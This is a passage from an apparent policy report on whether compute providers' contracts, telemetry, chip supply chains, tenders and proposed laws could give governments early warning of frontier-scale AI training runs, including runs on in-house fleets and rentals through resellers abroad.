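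Heim and colleagues propose a similar process with more steps. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It collects telemetry from known workloads on each, then uses these examples to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer requests or is already using a listed configuration, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what they intend to run. The provider then uses the classifier to check the answer, and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

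If the provider asks customers about their plans, it can use the classifier to look for false answers. Suppose eleven of the twelve frontier developers truthfully say that they are training, and one claims to be serving users. The provider then has to find one false statement among the 89 customers that deny training at frontier scale. The classifier has a 95% chance of flagging the dishonest customer, but on average it will also flag 4.4 of the 88 honest ones, so only about 18% of the flags will be correct. Even so, the provider would have only about five customers to call, and it could resolve most of these cases by asking for an explanation, which is far less serious for an innocent customer than a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report customers only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

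Collecting the examples could be expensive. At AWS's list price, 17,000 B200s cost about $210,000 an hour, and few providers will want to spend weeks running pretend training jobs on them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers simulate workloads and pool data with others that have similar hardware. A provider could perhaps also record a few realistic jobs while testing a new cluster for faults. Customers' own runs would be the cheapest source, but the provider would have to trust the customers' descriptions of them, and some contracts limit what it may record.

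### Reliability on identity, scale, purpose and timing

Whether a contract is more reliable than telemetry depends on what the provider wants to know. The contract is clearly better for identifying the customer, since power readings don't contain a name. However, Heim and colleagues warn that AI tools can already produce convincing images of fake identity documents. With only 100 customers to check, the provider could afford methods that banks reserve for risky clients, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately control a customer.

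A contract gives a dependable upper limit on the scale of a run. If a company has rented 500 H100s for a month, its provider can rule out a 10^26 FLOP run on those machines without looking at telemetry. The contract is much less reliable as an estimate of what the customer did. MiniMax's budget was more than four times what it spent on final runs, and OpenAI's 2024 budget was about fourteen times what it spent on them. To find the actual size of a run, the provider needs to measure how busy the chips were and determine which machines worked together.

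Telemetry is better evidence than a contract of what the compute is used for, at least for distinguishing conventional training from inference. Its advantage is smaller for reinforcement learning, and disappears if the customer has negotiated terms that rule out the measurements. Telemetry is also weak evidence of whether a model will be dangerous, because a run on protein data could look much like a run of the same size on ordinary text.

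A contract provides an earlier signal than telemetry, but telemetry shows far more accurately when a run begins. Anthropic disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Since Anthropic pays for most of its capacity whether or not it uses it, the delay may not have changed its orders or bills. A provider with suitable telemetry might have noticed that no large run had started.

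## Developers that own or control their computing power

When Google trains a model on its own machines, there is no sale, so no sales team learns of the run. Several of the developers most likely to attempt a frontier-scale run work this way. Others assemble the chips, building and power themselves, get capacity from a company that has invested in them, or apply for time on a public supercomputer. Each arrangement leaves some record, but few of these records are as useful as a cloud contract.

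| Record | Who holds it | When it exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal allocation | The company that owns the fleet | Whenever managers decide, perhaps the same week | Nothing, but outsiders don't see it |
| Chip order or lease | Chip supplier and buyer | Before delivery | Which project will use the chips |
| Building lease | Landlord and tenant | Before the machines arrive | Usually the chips, sometimes the final user |
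| Power agreement | Electricity utility and site owner | Before the site draws the power | The chips and often the final user |
| Agreement with an affiliated provider | Both companies | Before the provider sets capacity aside | The date and size of each run |
| Supercomputer award notice | Computing centre and funding agency; often public | Usually months before the time begins | How the project performs in practice |

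### Companies that train on their own machines

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. This unit converts other chips into H100s by their peak 8-bit speed. Google's finance chief has said around half of the company's AI computing serves its cloud business. From this and other clues, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the division behind the Gemini models, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 46% of those running.

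A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take up only 2.4% of DeepMind's capacity. Google can start one by moving chips from other jobs, and only its own staff need to know. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, which make up about three quarters of the company's computing power, so it has a record of most of the fleet. But its deliveries don't show whether Google will give the chips to DeepMind, a cloud customer or the systems that choose advertisements.

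Meta also divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. An estimate that assumed Meta would use the whole cluster would have overstated the run's size about threefold. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but Epoch AI considers their labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes they use much less computing power.

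Outsiders can learn more about SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, because most of its capacity is at two sites near Memphis. The larger, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) predicts that the site will eventually reach about 1,530 megawatts and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $58 billion. Epoch AI's sources include SpaceX's S-1 and an update from the local utility that mentions power requests. It also predicts from building plans how many cooling units SpaceX will add, since a site can't run more chips than it can cool.

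Epoch AI made this forecast in August 2026 and expects the site to reach that size in early 2027, so the public evidence gives roughly half a year's notice. But the dates are imprecise. Satellite images and company statements show only that the second batch of 110,000 GPUs came online between January and April 2026.

These records are most informative when one company uses a whole site. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind's. Google's total fleet is fairly well known, but how Google divides it is not. Records of SpaceX's sites have become harder to interpret since the company began renting part of them to Anthropic and others.

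### Leased buildings and separately acquired chips

A developer can also lease a building, arrange the power and acquire the chips itself. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its capacity from cloud companies, is moving towards this model with its $161 billion equipment lease from Broadcom. Anthropic or a partner still has to find somewhere to put the machines.

When a developer owns or controls its computing power, the hardware supplier is the outsider that knows most, because it has to know what hardware the developer wants and when. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter service between six weeks and six months after delivery. The order comes earlier still, so the supplier may have as much notice as a cloud provider would. The time between delivery and service can shrink, as it did at CoreWeave, which had cut its installation time from three months to weeks by late 2025. It can also grow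 unexpectedly. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 by months.

Chip makers don't always know who will use their products. Nvidia's immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and that firm's order book is then more informative. The name on a building lease can also be misleading, because developers sometimes share ownership of a data centre with investors through a joint venture or a company set up for that one project. According to Epoch AI, some of xAI's sites are owned this way, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will be too. A regulator searching property records for "Meta" might therefore miss a Meta site, though the outside investors presumably know it is Meta's.

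A landlord and a utility each see only part of the project. A utility can tell from a request for 50 megawatts that a site could hold a frontier-scale cluster, but the same power could run ordinary cloud servers. The regulator would have to combine several firms' records to get the information that a cloud provider can find in a single order form.

### Developers with close ties to their provider

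The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts in operation in November 2026. At the end of 2025 it held around 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it gains both from renting out the chips and from the success of Anthropic's models.

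Amazon and Anthropic do have contracts, and Amazon has the same billing records as any other provider. But executives probably settle much of the capacity as part of a wider partnership, long before ordinary sales staff handle an order. According to Epoch AI, the campus had reached about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, ten months before the companies announced Anthropic's commitment of over $100 billion. Earlier agreements must have covered that capacity, so a regulator that started from the announced deal would have been late.

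The provider's lack of independence is a bigger problem than timing. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer and an affiliated provider have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. An unaffiliated provider may also be reluctant to lose a large customer, but it doesn't usually own a share of what the customer builds.

Ties like these can also make it unclear which company some computing power belongs to. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on capacity that OpenAI doesn't pay for, and Epoch AI thinks this capacity could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Because these machines run finished models rather than train new ones, they matter more for estimating OpenAI's total computing power than for finding its training runs.

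### Public supercomputers

Governments also own large computers, and researchers apply for time on them. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU of the H100's generation. A project using the whole machine for 90 days at 34% utilisation could perform about 6×10^25 FLOP. A sixth of the machine would be enough to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time, but the operators have to share the machine among many projects.

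An application for time on a government supercomputer is in some ways a better signal than a cloud contract, because applicants have to explain what they want to compute and reviewers read the explanation before granting any time. The process is also slow. INCITE, the US Department of Energy's main programme of this kind, normally takes proposals by about June for time that starts the following January, and publishes the awards.

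Public machines are a small gap in practice. None of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks gets a significant part of its capacity from them, and a commercial developer is unlikely to want to describe its next model to a review panel. A much larger public machine could support training runs of 10^26 operations, but its operator would still choose the users in advance.

### How much lies outside cloud contracts

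No one publishes a list of frontier runs that identifies who owns the hardware for each, so the best available estimate comes from computing capacity. The table splits Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing capacity that five US developers used at the end of 2025 into capacity under cloud contracts and capacity in the developer's or its parent's own fleet. For SpaceXAI, the cloud column also includes a few smaller sites that SpaceX may own.

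| Developer | Total, millions of H100-equivalents | Under cloud contracts | Own or parent's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.74 | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Almost none | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 1.19 | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| All five | 6.13 | 3.08 | 3.04 |

About half of the computing power was therefore outside cloud contracts. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, the range is roughly 40% to 60%. In the unlikely case that every error pushes the share in the same direction, the range widens to between a third and 70%.

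These figures include the computing that serves users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training and, much more tentatively, that DeepMind uses around a million. Anthropic used about 670,000 if its cost split from the first half of 2025 still held at the end of the year. There is no good figure for Meta or SpaceXAI, but if they devoted between half and all of their capacity to research and training, the share of research and training computing outside cloud contracts is between 51% and 59%. The share for final training runs could be quite different, because those runs use only a small part of the research computing.

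The answer also depends on whether purchases from affiliated providers count as ordinary sales between separate companies. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025, both have close ties to it. Excluding Anthropic's capacity from that category leaves less than a third of the total as ordinary sales, and excluding the capacity Microsoft supplied to OpenAI would lower that share further.

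Counting large sites gives a lower figure. Of the three largest data centres in November 2026, New Carlisle serves Anthropic, Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, and the site in Abilene, Texas, serves OpenAI. Colossus 2, part of which SpaceX rents out, has 34% of the three sites' combined power. But three sites are a small sample, and none belongs to Google, the largest owner, presumably because it spreads its chips over more locations.

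Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only large US developers, mainly because its researchers know that part of the industry best. Adding Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs would raise the share outside cloud contracts. Adding Chinese developers could raise or lower it, since some rent and others own large fleets.

The split between developers that rent computing power and those that control their own is not stable. Meta signed several cloud contracts in late 2025 that may be worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully active. At the price Epoch AI assumes, that would rent roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents, about two thirds of what Meta's lab used at the end of that year. Even Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Some runs by companies with their own fleets may therefore depend on cloud contracts, while Anthropic's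 lease from Broadcom shifts capacity away from them.

### Treating a company as its own provider

Both main proposals for customer checks try to cover in-house computing. Heim and colleagues say that a large technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to name itself as a customer. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include companies such as Meta. Egan and Heim more tentatively suggest that such firms keep records, and call for more research. They also expect the US government would need additional legal authority, because the 2021 executive order they hoped to build on concerns companies that sell computing as a service.

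A rule for in-house computing would need a trigger other than a signed contract. The obvious choice is a manager's decision to give one project more than a certain number of connected accelerators. Another option is to regulate the cluster itself. President Biden's revoked 2023 order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough connections, regardless of who used it. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, so a cluster large enough for a 10^26-operation training run could have stayed below it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters capable of frontier training would fall below the limit.

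The main objection is that a company reporting on itself is not an independent source. In an ordinary cloud deal, the provider wants payment for every chip and the customer wants to receive every chip it pays for, so each has a reason to check the other's figures. When Google uses its own chips, nobody outside the company has a bill to compare with its report. Banks complied poorly with US reporting rules for over a decade, even though they were reporting on other people's money rather than their own. Regulators did not enforce the rules until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply.

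Heim and colleagues suggest unannounced checks, a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, and a whistleblower scheme. For affiliated companies, they add rules to keep the provider sufficiently independent of the developer, and possibly limits on the partnerships. These measures would make false reports riskier, but inspectors would need Google's scheduling records to find out which chips DeepMind was using.

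One reply is that companies with enough hardware of their own to train a frontier model are few and already known. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it began with seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. A government can identify these companies without sales contracts and regularly ask them what they plan to train.

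This reply is convincing about who the developers are, but weaker on when their training runs happen and how large they are. A regulator that asks Google every three months can miss a run that starts and finishes between requests, and it has no separate record to check Google's answer against. Cloud contracts with established developers can also fail to reveal new runs, but the provider can at least confirm how much capacity the developer rents.

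The list may also be incomplete. To find less familiar developers, Epoch AI looked for unusually high scores on public tests and leaderboards, which works only after a developer has finished a model and someone has tested it. If a newcomer bought its own chips, its supplier or a chip registry would reveal the newcomer earlier. Neither would reveal a new training run at Google, which could use chips it has owned for a year.

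## Buyers who rent through intermediaries or in small amounts

When a developer rents computing power through a reseller, the cloud provider's contract may name the reseller instead of the developer. A reseller rents capacity from a provider and sells it on to its own customers. Other developers sign with the provider in their own name but order so few accelerators that its sales team has no reason to get involved.

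### What each company in a chain knows

In a long chain, a chip maker sells to a server builder, an owner buys the servers, a cloud company operates them, a reseller rents some of the capacity, and the user runs its work on it. One company can fill several of these roles, and the owner may be only an investor. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a reprint of a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, describes a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Its manager had already found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia.

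| Company | What it learns from its own deals | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips each server builder bought | Who will rent them |
| Server builder | Who bought the servers and where they went | Who will rent them, unless it helped find the customer |
| Owner | How much the cloud company pays, and for how long | How the cloud company divides the machines |
| Cloud company | The reseller's name, total capacity and dates | The reseller's customers |
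| Reseller | Each customer's name and share of the capacity | Whether the customer acts for someone else or rents more elsewhere |
| User | What it will run and when | Little that matters here |

Suppose a reseller rents 17,000 connected B200s. If one developer takes all of them, it can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If fifty customers take 340 each, none of them can do more than about 2×10^24 FLOP in that time. The cloud company has the same contract with the reseller in both cases, but the reseller could tell the two cases apart from its order book before any work began.

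### Chinese companies and Southeast Asian data centres

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, so many Chinese companies rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, with roughly three quarters of that share in Southeast Asia (UA.News, *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*).

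One deal shows almost the whole chain from chipmaker to user. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a US server builder, which sold 32 racks containing 2,304 Blackwell GPUs to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Aivres found INF Tech as a customer and that Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. The servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

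Indosat and Aivres both knew the user's name before the machines arrived. The contract gave them an early signal, but they had no reason to pass it on, since lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. At 34% utilisation, the cluster could do about 1.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the European Union's threshold. INF Tech's line of business doesn't suggest a frontier model, although a provider would have to rely on the company's own account of that.

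The contract may also not name everyone who uses the machines. Representatives of Fudan University reportedly attended the negotiations, and INF Tech's founder heads the university's AI institute, but only INF Tech signed. The report does not show that the university uses the machines. If it did use them, checking who owns INF Tech would probably not reveal it.

ByteDance's arrangements are much larger. According to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), also based on a Wall Street Journal report, the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud planned to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance, using hardware that could cost more than $2.5 billion. That would be enough for a run of over 2×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell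 GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, so it knew its customer well. Aolani was founded only in late 2023 and has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, so a government that wanted to ask it about ByteDance might first have to work out who owns it.

In both deals, the company renting out the chips knew who the user was. The US government was less able to find out, because the contract was with a foreign provider rather than an American cloud company. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States, where Washington has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence.

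A contract with a foreign provider can also name a company that looks local. Mint describes a Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia through subsidiaries in the region. The data centre knew who the customer was, but someone who saw only the registered name would not have. In another case, a Beijing company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. A regulator relying on the original plan would have misidentified both the customer and its home country.

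Reconstructing a chain of intermediaries afterwards is slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and US agencies suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A developer could have completed several 90-day training runs in that time.

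The evidence for some other cases is thinner. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, U.S. official says* (2025) reports that an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, said that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had used Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that the Chinese embassy called his comments unfounded. Even if Kratsios was right about the servers, his "likely" suggests that the US government knew more about where they were than about what Moonshot ran on them.

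Two later reports about Moonshot show how much a provider can learn from a customer that deals with it directly. Moonshot signed a $150 million contract for B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, due to begin operating as early as 2027. It reportedly agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with a more typical 15%, so the provider could tell that Moonshot badly wanted the capacity. Moonshot then abandoned the deal after a US rule of November 2026 tightened limits on remote access, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

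Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, reports that Moonshot was also in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs for inference, and was interested in training capacity too. If the GPUs were B200s, 8,000 of them could do nearly 5×10^25 FLOP of training in 90 days, so the operator would have a good reason to ask about Moonshot's plans.

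### Records held by buyers and lenders

Public tender documents revealed that Shenzhen University had used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. According to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carries the Reuters report, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Yunda Technology supplied the account.

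The report doesn't establish whether AWS had the university's name or only Yunda's. AWS said it complied with all applicable laws, and US rules at the time did not treat cloud access to the chips as an export. AWS could therefore have known who the user was without having to report it.

The amount was also tiny. At AWS's 2026 reservation price, $28,000 buys about 5,400 H100-hours, or four weeks on one eight-chip machine, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP run. The case is good evidence that a reseller can separate a cloud company from its users, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a frontier-scale customer could go unnoticed in the same way.

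Reuters found a more relevant tender from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China in Suzhou. The institute wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, for an unspecified purpose. If all 4,000 chips could work on one job at 34% utilisation, they could do about 3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A company in Hefei won the order, but the document did not name the cloud provider, which might have had the telemetry, and Reuters could not identify it.

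A tender can be an earlier signal than a contract, because a public body normally publishes it before choosing a supplier. The Suzhou institute issued its tender in March, and a second document showed the supplier in April. Tenders can also state what the money is for. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes a state-backed chip-design centre that spent 600,000 yuan on an AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. The centre was paying to use a finished model, but someone who saw only the bill might have guessed that it was renting three times as many chips as Shenzhen University.

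But these tenders are an early signal only if someone reads them soon after they appear, and Reuters published its findings in August, months later. Buyers can also change their minds. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but later said it had not gone ahead. Private companies such as ByteDance and Moonshot don't have to put their purchases out to public tender.

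A lender may hold a similar record for a private company. In August 2026 a Beijing bank agreed to finance 32 servers with B300 chips for the firm Lingmeixin, and two days later entered the loan in a database run by the Chinese central bank's credit unit. The entry listed Moonshot as the company renting the servers, according to Bloomberg's account in Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片*. After Bloomberg asked for comment in November, the entry no longer mentioned Moonshot. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and never took part in the loan, so the record may have been wrong.

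If the entry was correct, it linked a user to particular hardware within days of the financing. The quantity was again small, since 32 servers would normally hold 256 chips, half the number that AWS lets a customer book in one self-service block. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* adds that the contracts valued each server at about 350% more than the going US rate, so an estimate of the number of chips based on the loan's value would have been far too high.

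### Training runs that fit within self-service limits

Some useful models take so little computing to train that their developers could rent it without negotiating. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks. One organisation can now reserve up to that many accelerators through AWS's self-service product. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so V3 would not have produced a cloud contract, but a company that rents could attempt a run of the same size.

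V3 was cheap partly because of its design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, since the software sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

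Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much.

The table compares V3 with two other runs whose developers published the number of chips and the duration. MiniMax gave figures for the reinforcement learning stage of M1, a reasoning model from 2025. INTELLECT-1 is a small language model that Prime Intellect, a US start-up, trained in late 2024 on machines on three continents.

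| Training run | Accelerators | Length | Chip-hours | Smallest AWS self-service reservation that would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 8 weeks | 2.8 million | One block of 512 B200s for about 100 days |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 512 H800s | 3 weeks | 260,000 | One block of 512 H100s for three weeks |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 weeks | At most 113,000 | One block of 112 H100s for six weeks |

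In principle, a buyer could therefore reserve enough capacity for any of the three through the AWS console. A run the size of V3 would cost about $15 million at AWS's 2026 prices, which is a lot for an online purchase but well below what AWS allows.

However, developers need computing for more than the final run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run made up roughly a tenth to a quarter of R&D computing. If the same was true of V3, the whole project would have taken between 11 and 28 million chip-hours. A customer that used its full AWS allowance for 182 days would get about 9 million. A developer inventing its own methods would therefore probably need to negotiate for more capacity, while one that copied a published recipe might need far fewer experiments and be able to buy its capacity without talking to a salesperson.

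INTELLECT-1 is the weakest evidence that reservations and contracts would miss a frontier run. Combining accelerators' results at every step is impractical over the internet, so Prime Intellect let each site train separately for about a hundred steps before the sites combined their updates. This removed the need for one large connected cluster, which is one reason to place a single large order. But the model had only 10 billion parameters and took about 6×10^22 FLOP, about 1,600 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. A dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would still need tens of thousands of H100s, and most of the sites would have to be large enough for their operators to notice the customer.

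### Better methods and other people's models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes a run of 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5×10^25 FLOP in two years, which is about the most an organisation could do with AWS's current self-service allowance of B200s. A developer could then reach that ability without a negotiated contract, even if laws and reservation limits stayed the same.

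Frontier companies can use the same improvements on much larger clusters, so a small run will usually reproduce an ability that a bigger model already had. A government can therefore still concentrate on the largest orders if it wants to know when an ability first appears, but it will lose track of more developers every year if it wants to know everyone who has a particular dangerous ability. Egan and Heim accept that a compute threshold may have to fall as training becomes more efficient, though it could rise if society gets better at managing the risks. A lower legal threshold would cover more developers, but it would not make small self-service orders easier to notice.

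Post-training creates a larger gap, because the developer can start from a model that someone else paid to train. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and said it approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable. A company that downloads K3 benefits from the computing Moonshot used to train it without renting any of it. If the company then improves the model, its computing provider sees an order only for the extra work.

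That order can be small even for a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 160 of them could hold this, and intermediate results would require some more. The total is still well below the 512 accelerators in one AWS block. Some methods adjust only a small fraction of the parameters and need less memory.

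MiniMax trained M1 from a model of its own, using three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, and put the rental cost at about $535,000. Its provider presumably already knew MiniMax as a customer that spends over $100 million a year, so the order would have been unremarkable. A newcomer doing the same work would look like any of the thousands of customers who fine-tune models. The provider could not tell from either order whether the finished model would be much more capable than the one the customer started with.

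### Combining the records of several companies

When a customer splits its purchases among several providers, each provider sees only part of the customer's total computing capacity. Customers often do this for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from many suppliers, partly because no single supplier has enough capacity. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to identify customers whose combined purchases would exceed a threshold.

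Providers could do this without showing one another their customer lists. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share while keeping the rest secret. Each provider would list the customers whose use was near the threshold, and the calculation would reveal only those that also used a lot of computing elsewhere. The providers, or a regulator, would then add up each customer's capacity and ask the customer about it.

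The method compares identifiers, so it works only if two providers record the same customer the same way. A parent company and its subsidiary would count as different customers unless both providers had traced who owns them, so the ownership checks described earlier have to come first. Because few companies want computing on this scale, Egan and Heim think a government team could also run its own investigations and spot checks.

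Ownership checks would have worked well for the Chinese developer whose Malaysian contract Mint describes, provided that someone traced the ownership beyond the local company. They would be less effective for a genuine reseller such as Yunda, whose owners may have no connection to Shenzhen University, so the provider also has to ask Yunda who its customers are. The US rule of November 2026 applies this approach further up the supply chain. Under the rule, chip sellers are expected to obtain information about their data-centre customers' own customers and those customers' owners (National Law Review, 2026). Chip sellers had previously allowed cloud companies to rent up to half of their GPUs to Chinese clients. In response to the rule, they began refusing to supply any cloud company that rented capacity to such clients at all, as Leon reports from CNBC in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers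 That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Sellers can evidently find out who their customers rent to when their own sales depend on it.

Sharing information among providers raises a problem under US antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. If AWS and Microsoft know each other's large customers and how much they buy, they could use the information to keep prices high or divide the market. Egan and Heim cite an encouraging precedent, a statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is imperfect because the technical details of an attack are much less useful for fixing prices than a list of a competitor's biggest customers. Egan and Heim want the two agencies to publish guidance for compute providers, and suggest that Congress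 could pass a law to protect information sharing among them if necessary.

Reporting to a government instead of competitors avoids much of the difficulty. Heim and Egan recommend that the Commerce Department collect figures from US providers every six months on how much computing they have contracted to each region, including small orders. A sudden rise in small orders from one country could mean that customers were splitting larger projects or moving minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. These totals would take little work to collect and would not identify anyone. But they would leave out the largest cases in Southeast Asia, because Indosat and Aolani are not US companies and would have no reason to send the Commerce Department their figures unless their own governments or chip suppliers required it.

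## Laws that attach duties to the contract

A law about training runs can impose duties when a customer signs for capacity, when a supplier ships the chips, when training starts, or when the computation used in training passes a set number of operations. An earlier trigger gives a government more time but less information about the model. The table compares the main laws and proposals by trigger.

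| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who has the duty | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | A transaction that could lead to the training of a large model, such as a signed agreement | US compute providers | A technical definition, to follow later | Not in force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A customer's use of enough computing to train a covered model | Operators of large clusters | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed |
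| EU AI Act, 2024 | The model reaches the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Developers | 10^25 operations | In force |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Knowledge that a data centre provides, or will provide, capacity to certain foreign companies | Chip suppliers and data centre operators | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | In force |

### Reporting a signed agreement

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on "infrastructure as a service", the trade term for renting out computing power over a network. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report the use of their products for large AI training. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating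 Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that each provider would also have needed a written programme for identifying customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), bases the identity checks on a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

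The reporting duty comes closer than any other US proposal to using the contract as a warning. The department's example of a reportable transaction was a foreign company signing an agreement with a US provider to train a large model. The provider would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of having "knowledge" of one. US export law uses the same term and defines it to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by ignoring obvious signs. The report would have included the expected number of operations and the expected start and end dates of the run. CoreWeave's master agreements with OpenAI and Meta contain none of these details.

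In the earlier example, the developer signs an agreement for 17,000 B200s and begins its 10^26 FLOP run 100 days later. If the developer were foreign and the agreement mentioned the run, the report would reach the government at least 85 days before training started.

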